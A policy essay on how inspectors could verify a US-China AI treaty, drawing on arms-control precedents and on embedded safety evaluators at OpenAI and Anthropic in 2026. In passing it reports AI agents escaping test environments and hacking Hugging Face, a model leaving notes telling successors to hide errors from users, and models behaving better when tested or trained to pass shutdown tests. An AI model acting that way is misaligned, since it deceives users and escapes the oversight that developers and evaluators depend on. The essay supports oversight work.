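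Escorts are the protection that interferes least with inspection. American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors at Magna throughout, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host do the same as long as the escort causes no delay. In a data hall, escorts get in the way of almost nothing, because inspectors can still read serial numbers with an escort present. The convention also lets the host sit in on every interview and object to irrelevant questions, but an engineer is unlikely to report a secret training run with a government official in the room. An AI treaty that relied on interviews would therefore need a right to private ones, and the host would have to accept that some of these conversations might go beyond the treaty.

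Inspectors might also recruit sources. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, draws on his time as a CIA officer to advise colleagues on finding sources in the AI industry. He observes that many people there are conflicted about their work, and that an appeal to AI safety may move some of them more than an appeal to patriotism. His advice is for American officers, but a Chinese intelligence service could make a similar appeal. A resident inspector who spent months talking to worried engineers about safety would have a natural opportunity to do so.

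Hosts can't easily check what inspectors send home either. The convention protects inspectors' living quarters and papers, as START did, and allows them to write to headquarters in code. These rules stop a host from reading the inspectors' findings, but they also protect stolen information. American officials worried in 1988 that a Soviet engineer could take equipment from a local electronics store to his private rooms, where guards couldn't enter, and turn it into a listening device. Restricting resident inspectors' communications, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would make it harder to send out stolen information, but also harder to report a violation quickly. A treaty could still allow one short daily message in an agreed format.

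### Equipment that both sides can trust

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may bring only equipment of types the member states have approved. The inspectorate keeps custody of this equipment and protects it against tampering. When a team arrives, the host can check each item against its description and turn away any that don't match.

A check like that can catch an unauthorized camera but is less likely to catch a hidden function inside a permitted device, as the Iraqi relays showed if Gellman's account is right. Baker and colleagues propose a more thorough method for taps and sensors, in which the inspecting party delivers more devices than it needs and the host chooses some to take apart. If five of 100 devices contained a hidden transmitter and the host dismantled 20, it would have about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. If only one device were rigged,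 the chance would be 20 percent. In either case, the host would still have to recognize the transmitter when it took the device apart.

The host could instead supply all the equipment and have inspectors work on its computers, without phones. This protects secrets well, but the host would see every file that inspectors opened and learn what they suspected. It could then alter other files before inspectors read them. To avoid this, inspectors could request far more records than they planned to read and privately choose which ones to open.

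Information barriers are the strictest protection. They came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way to inspect plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A radiation detector would measure a closed container. An expert who saw the full readings could learn a good deal about the design, so a computer inside a shielded box would compare them with agreed limits, and inspectors would see only whether the container had passed. The checks included whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

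Both sides need to be able to trust a box that outputs only yes or no. The host fears that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspecting party fears that the host has rigged it to always output yes. Cankaya's proposal that each side rely on its own computers addresses the same problem.

AI inspectors could use a barrier for questions that a computer can settle, such as whether the model in use matches the one the company tested, whether the re-run reproduced the declared result, or whether the job was below the limit. The inspecting party would learn the answer without seeing the weights or code, which would protect nearly everything in the table above except knowledge of the site.

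Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can ask whatever they like. Twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among a million. An inspector could work out the size of a secret dataset by repeatedly asking whether it was above a given number. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

The other drawback is that when the answer is no, someone has to look at the material the barrier was protecting to find out why. A treaty would have to say beforehand who may look and how soon, or the parties would have to negotiate after every alarm.

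Protecting knowledge of the site takes simpler precautions, because an inspector has to see the building. A host can take visitors along a fixed route and keep them away from the power controls. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also keep inspectors from passing a weapons laboratory on the way to a data center.

### Whether the secrets leak anyway

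Choussat and Khoja think these precautions matter less than they seem to, because states can already steal what inspectors would see. They give reasons but no data.

In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. According to the indictment, he copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. His case shows that one employee with ordinary access could take a great deal using simple methods, but not how often others do the same without being caught.

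*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, describes 38 ways to get at a company's model weights and five levels of security against them. It concluded that companies could not yet reach the fifth level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but attackers have gained new tools too. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

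The most recent official evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling US companies' models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent their requests through a gray market of resellers to hide where they came from. The agencies say distillation made the companies' development faster and cheaper.

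China called the accusation "groundless", The Straits Times reported. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of the Chinese models in mind. The broad claim could still be right, but outsiders can't check it.

If it is right, American companies are losing something valuable through their public products, even without inspectors. But distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities. It doesn't reveal the weights, the code, unreleased models, failed experiments or customers' data. It also suggests that the Chinese companies lack the weights, since a company with a copy of Claude on its own servers would have little reason to pay for thousands of accounts and hide behind resellers to ask it questions.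 Chinese intelligence may have weights that it hasn't shared, but distillation is weak evidence that everything leaks anyway.

Leaks through public products may also shrink. The agencies urge American companies to verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that run day and night. Companies can send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An agreement that gave inspectors wide access because secrets were leaking in 2026 might still be in force after the companies had stopped the leaks.

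Inspectors would in some ways find it harder than spies to steal information, because the host knows their names and employers and can have someone follow them all day. American officials in 1988 even disagreed about whether to keep known Soviet agents out or let some in and watch them. But inspectors can ask to see a file and will understand it. Mulligan doubts that the average CIA officer would recognize a valuable piece of technical talk about AI. If Chinese officers have the same trouble, trained inspectors reading code would tell Beijing things that its spies now overlook.

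Some inspections, such as an escorted visit to a data hall with covered screens, would therefore add little to what a rival can already learn from satellites, suppliers and spies. For logs and code, poor security reduces the added risk from inspection only to the extent that spies already deliver the same material, and how soon they deliver it matters a great deal. If algorithms improve threefold a year, and inspectors could send home a new method after one month while spies needed three, the two months gained would be equivalent to about 20 percent more computing power. If the spies needed nine months, the inspectors' eight-month lead would be equivalent to about twice the computing power.

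Choussat and Khoja don't estimate that delay, and the theft cases don't show it. American companies could begin to estimate it by checking how long Chinese models took to show signs of using methods the companies had kept secret. They would have to allow for methods that Chinese researchers had invented independently.

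## Outside evaluators inside US companies since September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside safety assessors work inside their companies, although no AI company admits foreign inspectors. These assessors are the closest thing the industry has to resident observers, because they stay for weeks or months and see some of the records an inspector would want.

The companies, however, chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms with them, and no treaty obliges a company to keep them. The evaluators are American or come from a friendly country (two, Apollo Research and Faculty, began in London), so a company that lets them in isn't showing its work to a rival government.

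### From a pledge to signed agreements

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. According to CNBC (2026), METR took no payment for the work. The researchers' August report revealed how large the attack had been, though they called their investigation "brief" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

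On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-page White House accord, which encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It also falls short of Altman's promise, since an auditor could review a company's documents without working there.

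In September, Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behavior. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September pledge and feared that the company was retreating from it.

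Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to start in early December, so they should end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's team will stay for four months and can't finish before the middle of March.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its public release, after the developer had finished training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development, when agents escaped from OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests.

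Apollo gives three more general reasons. A company uses its models internally long before it sells them, and a model that doesn't follow its developers' intentions could do damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and what staff do when they see something worrying. Finally, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise.

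Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run itself. They would study checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training), the tasks the model practiced on, its recorded attempts, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

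Training records can also help outsiders interpret a good test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with access to the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

This is good evidence against relying on final tests, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have stopped the attack, although TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe they might have. An evaluator would have had to spot the flaw in the test environment beforehand, or read the agents' messages during the attack, and then persuade somebody to stop the test. Reconstructing the attack afterward, as METR and Redwood did, is easier.

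Inspectors would have an even stronger reason than Apollo to look earlier, because under an AI treaty the training may itself be the violation.

### What OpenAI lets the evaluators see

Each of OpenAI's four outside groups has a narrow assignment. Some of their work concerns reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and computers score the results.

| Group | What it examines | What it gets | Main limit |
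|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code and training data, checkpoints, records of flagged behavior | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records, with freedom to set its own priorities | Covers one run; a broader second assessment still needs an agreement |
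| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Several models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Access to models' internal workings, which it studies with its own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

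The evaluators have been open about these limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limitations publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers what he considers an evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

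Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's employees use. She told NPR that this and the limits on conversations were like being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Choussat and Khoja would give Chinese inspectors access to internal messages, among other records.

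Apollo's team may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can propose others. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The team can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

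Some of this is reasonable, since an engineer's offhand remark can be wrong or give away a trade secret. But an engineer couldn't report a violation in confidence under these rules, because the company would learn of the conversation before it properly began.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Suppose a company did 200 training runs in a year, and ten of them produced a model that deceived its users. Evaluators who chose 20 runs at random would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the company chose the 20, it could leave out all ten, and the evaluators could study every file they received without learning about the problem.

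OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and it may withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. It has promised Apollo not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering, but Apollo can't easily check that without knowing what the withheld files contain. In early December, Nightingale's researchers said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

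### What the evaluators asked for

Six days after the two pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and other evaluators. The letter lists five conditions, and the OpenAI agreements meet some of them much better than others.

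1. Evaluators should be independent of the company. It shouldn't own them, give them other significant business or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Companies should admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few interests, such as privacy and security.
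4. The company shouldn't retaliate against evaluators whose conclusions it dislikes, and their funding should be secure even then.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data would be an exception.

OpenAI clearly meets the second condition, on the number of organizations. It is less clear whether it meets the third. Transluce controls what its report says, will give a complete version to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety, and will disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a much wider category than the signatories had in mind, and the ban on publishing results about internal models has no stated end date. On retaliation, Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee,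 but Transluce's summary of the terms mentions no protection against lawsuits. The fifth is the one condition that OpenAI plainly fails.

Apollo Research also wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer would rather not show. Its own conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, though it has said publicly that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract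 work.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor considering an unfavorable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR is in a better position than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it studies employ thousands.

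One proposed remedy is for the government to license the evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has promoted this idea since 2025, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress included it in a bill in July 2026. California's governor has since signed two similar laws, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. A license could make evaluators answerable to a public authority. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without such oversight they might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

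### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. They had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. All three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on AI safety, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

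Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired link their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the underlying reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The third, Wang, says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, in an inbox she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed from her account.

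OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says that an investigation found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information, that each of the three broke company policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to the company, including that it keep its commitment to embed outside auditors.

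OpenAI doesn't dispute that contact with an evaluator was part of the case. The two sides disagree about whether that contact broke the rules, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing what the employees sent. Even if OpenAI is right about the breaches, it could still have made its staff more cautious around evaluators. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

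The dismissals matter for inspections because many inspection proposals, including two of Baker and colleagues' six layers, depend on employees who aren't afraid to talk. If an American engineer can lose a job over messages to an American nonprofit that the company itself invited in, confiding in a Chinese official would be far riskier. Company rules or a promise from the chief executive would not be enough, so an AI treaty would have to protect such conversations in each country's own law. Its negotiators would also need to define in advance which information an employee may hand over.

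### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

Some American industries have had resident inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant. They can walk through the plant without an escort, and the commission can order it to close. The NRC generally moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

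Resident inspectors didn't prevent one of the worst near misses in the American nuclear industry. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimeter of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the owner postpone an inspection of the lid, and the commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced that decision. This is evidence of capture, the tendency of regulators to adopt the interests of the industry they regulate, but more at headquarters than among the inspectors on site.

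The largest banks have many more resident examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had kept information from the examiners, and that the examiners had failed to pursue warnings such as repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. The problem was that the examiners had too little reason to doubt what the bank told them, rather than a lack of access or staff.

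Capture is hard to measure, because a clean report can come from a friendly inspector or a well-run plant. The best evidence comes from inside the regulators. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its president's request and found examiners too deferential to the banks. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She said that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her. A court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right, as at OpenAI.

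A foreign inspector would be much less likely to be lenient with the host. A Chinese official in California wouldn't expect a later job at OpenAI, and the government at home would want violations found. That official would be more tempted to treat an honest mistake as cheating. Foreign residents could still grow fond of their hosts, as the marriages at Votkinsk suggest, so the NRC's practice of rotating inspectors would be worth copying.

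### What carries over to foreign inspectors

The companies are now settling practical details that treaty negotiators would otherwise have to work out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for secure rooms and equipment on site, employee interviews, disputes over access, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Transluce plans to publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. This practice would suit treaty inspectors especially well, because a government could see where its inspectors had been unable to look, and decide whether that was tolerable, without the list revealing any secrets.

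OpenAI won't show its internal messages to METR, and American companies may never voluntarily show theirs to Beijing. But a treaty could require them to, much as the law requires banks to open confidential files to examiners. Public authorities already have more power over these companies than invited evaluators do. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and a state in a lawsuit can ask a court to order a company to hand over records. The companies' reluctance shows how much resistance a government would have to overcome, perhaps partly by paying them.

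The pilots provide almost no evidence about the hardest part of an inspector's job, which is catching a host that lies. Apollo's first condition for a useful assessment is that OpenAI gives it truthful records, and Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. None of the four groups has to account for the company's chip-hours or consider that a government might be helping the company deceive them.

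Evaluators could collect some of that evidence with fairly little effort. With the company's permission, a few engineers could disguise a harmless training run as several hundred ordinary jobs, invent matching messages and paperwork, and see whether the evaluators found it. Repeating the exercise with different disguises would show how often a skilled person recognizes one piece of a hidden run. Nobody has measured that rate, and the case for reading a developer's logs largely depends on it. The company would have to give the evaluators access to its job logs and Slack messages during the exercise.

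## Whose inspectors they would be, and whether governments would admit them

An AI company can invite outside evaluators itself, but only a government can admit another country's inspectors. Most technical work on verification doesn't address that decision. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions may bind earlier than technical limits" but don't analyze those frictions. Past treaties and the diplomacy of 2026 give some idea of which inspectors Washington and Beijing might admit, and on what terms.

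### Rival officials or international staff

When only two countries make a treaty, they nearly always inspect each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own officials 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. These inspectors work for a body that the treaty created or for an existing agency.

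These percentages are based on small numbers of mechanisms, and one treaty can contribute several. If every mechanism belongs to one group or the other, the percentages imply 61 bilateral mechanisms, of which three used institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, of which 18 did. The bilateral treaties that the article names, such as INF and START, were all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 percent may mostly reflect how those two governments behaved. They are still the closest precedent for the United States and China.

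One argument for an international staff is that it would need fewer sets of visits. Two countries that inspect each other need two sets, but 20 countries would need 380, one for each combination of inspector and host. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that an international staff's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If American inspectors reported a hidden training run in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could call the report a pretext for sanctions, and other governments would have only Washington's word for it. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the same report from Brazilian, Indian and Norwegian inspectors.

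However, the two governments that had to act on the report might prefer their own inspectors. An American president deciding whether to hold back American companies would probably trust the findings more if Americans had seen the Chinese chips themselves. Because of the UNSCOM affair, each government would also wonder which members of an international team were reporting to someone else.

In 1991, after years of running rival nuclear programs, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects plants in both countries. A similar agency for AI could send each side's experts to the other's sites under shared rules, with outsiders present to confirm their findings.

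A deal between two countries would also leave out many of the places that matter. American companies rent chips in other countries, and most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. A global agency would struggle to admit Taiwan as a member because Beijing regards it as part of China. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for half a century though Taiwan is not a member, under old agreements that also involve the United States. An AI agency that wanted to monitor TSMC's factories would need a similarly awkward arrangement.

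### Recruiting people who understand AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer lucrative alternatives. An AI agency would compete for the people whom the companies it inspects most want to hire.

The total cost would be small by the industry's standards. Two hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of 3,300 H100 chips. But international organizations have fixed pay scales, and an agency that paid the market rate would pay its engineers more than its director general. It could limit the expense by hiring technicians to count chips and check seals, and paying the highest salaries only to the few people who had to read code or judge whether a human had really supervised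 an AI system's research.

The OPCW generally makes its staff leave after seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives away experienced people. An AI agency could instead follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which moves its resident inspectors to another plant but keeps them on staff. The agency would also need a rule about where inspectors can work after they leave. Competitors would want to hire a former inspector who had read a company's code, but a two-year ban on working for any AI company would discourage good candidates from applying.

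Inspection rules would age quickly too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 largely still work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Governments can be slow to amend a treaty's lists even when they agree. Members of the chemical treaty added chemicals to its schedules for the first time in November 2019, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be about twelve times as efficient after the 27 months between the attack and the change taking effect. An expert body would therefore need the power to lower a computing limit without every parliament's approval, and governments don't give up that power easily.

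Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization instead of using the IAEA. It would copy the OPCW's way of involving industry, and its technical design would draw on the CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests through a network planned to have 337 facilities. An AI monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with activity records that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a member asked.

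The most original part of the proposal is that an anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. No government would have to make an accusation, which governments are reluctant to do when the accused country has a powerful ally. The host could still refuse to admit the inspectors, however. The trigger would also have to produce far fewer false alarms than the power sensors tested so far would at a large site. Volunteered records would do little to expose a cheater, who would send records that showed nothing wrong.

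The United States and China have signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. The CTBTO's sensors work, but the organization can't carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. An AI agency modeled on it could end up with a monitoring network and no inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether Washington and Beijing would agree to any of it.

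### What the United States has accepted and refused

The United States has hosted resident foreign inspectors under two treaties. Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched the gates at Magna from 1988 to 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention brought OPCW inspectors to the plants where the US Army destroyed its chemical weapons. They had to be present whenever a plant was destroying weapons, until the last plant, in Kentucky, finished in July 2023.

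In both cases the inspectors were watching something the United States was giving up. Magna had stopped making the banned motors before the Soviets arrived, and the nerve gas was obsolete. Resident inspectors at a frontier AI company would instead sit beside work on which American power is expected to depend for the next decade, so the American record of hosting residents is less encouraging than its length suggests.

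Congress has accepted inspections of private companies before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with limits. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 then let the president refuse any inspection that he determined might threaten national security, although the treaty gives host countries no such right. The act also barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories.

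An AI treaty could hardly work under a copy of the first rule, with its exception for national security. Presidents rarely have reason to call a paint factory a matter of national security, but the American and Chinese governments already describe frontier AI that way, so the exception could cover every important site. China could pass the same law and cite the American one. The rule on samples would do less harm, because proposals for a mutually trusted data center inside the host's territory would keep code and weights there anyway.

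American companies also have constitutional protection against searches. Under the Senate's conditions, if a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause before the inspection can go ahead. Satellite images and a gap in the chip accounts might not persuade a judge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches, since national authorities might be lax with their own companies and foreign ones might overreach. In the United States, an American judge would probably have to approve them too.

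The chemical industry supported inspections of its plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, spent years helping negotiators design rules that protected trade secrets, and its members allowed trial inspections at their plants. The industry also had a financial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty.

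The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators worked for more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and wouldn't help catch violators. The same fermenters can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so a visit to a declared plant might show little. The other countries didn't go ahead without the United States.

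For inspection, AI looks more like biology than chemistry, because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work and an expert visitor could remember valuable methods. But some AI companies, unlike the drug companies, have asked for help with verification. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 employees' statement, although supporting research on monitoring tools is much easier than agreeing to host Chinese officials. Governments could also give AI companies a reason to accept inspection, as the chemical industry had, for example by letting them sell models and chips freely only among countries that accept inspection.

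### What China has accepted

China lets international inspectors into some of its nuclear and chemical plants. In 2002 it became the first nuclear-armed member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, describes IAEA inspectors working alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese bodies answer to ministries that the Communist Party leads. According to the essay, independent regulators are unlikely in China, but competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals, and the nuclear arrangement could be a model for AI.

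OPCW inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants too. At Haerbaling, in the northeast, they verify the destruction of shells that the Japanese army abandoned during the Second World War. Japan pays for the work and helps carry it out. China is less willing when an inspection might embarrass it. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of COVID-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

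American officials have also inspected Chinese businesses. The US Commerce Department checks that foreign buyers use sensitive American goods as they promised, and China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits in China. In October 2022, after long delays in these visits, Washington announced that it would restrict companies it couldn't check within 60 days. Beijing began to cooperate, and by December Washington had taken about two dozen Chinese companies off its list of unverified buyers.

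In the second case that year, American regulators gained access to Chinese audit files. China had long kept them from examining how its accounting firms audited companies listed in New York, arguing in part that the papers might contain state secrets. Under a US law, those companies risked being barred from American stock exchanges. In the autumn of 2022, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine and read complete working papers.

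These cases are better evidence than nuclear safeguards that Beijing might admit a rival's officials to private companies. Both times it gave way to avoid losing something it valued. But the access was one-way, and the auditors' papers were worth much less than the code for a frontier model. Washington also has less to threaten in AI because it already withholds its best chips. It tightened the limits again on 16 November 2026, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China had placed few orders even for the second-tier Nvidia H200, which it may buy under license.

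Chinese regulators have much wider access to Chinese AI companies than any foreigner. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's rules for generative AI services let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public. A national standards committee has also published guidance that lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape their test environments. The rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory. The rules Zhao describes also might not cover a company that trained a model only for its own use, which is the kind of model that would matter most for a treaty on automated AI research.

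According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the Chinese government has recently sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning commission into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. The same commentary notes that some agencies lack the skills to judge such models, while many of the best specialists work at research institutes with no power to demand access. Chinese officials could therefore end up asking foreign inspectors to confirm things their own government had never checked.

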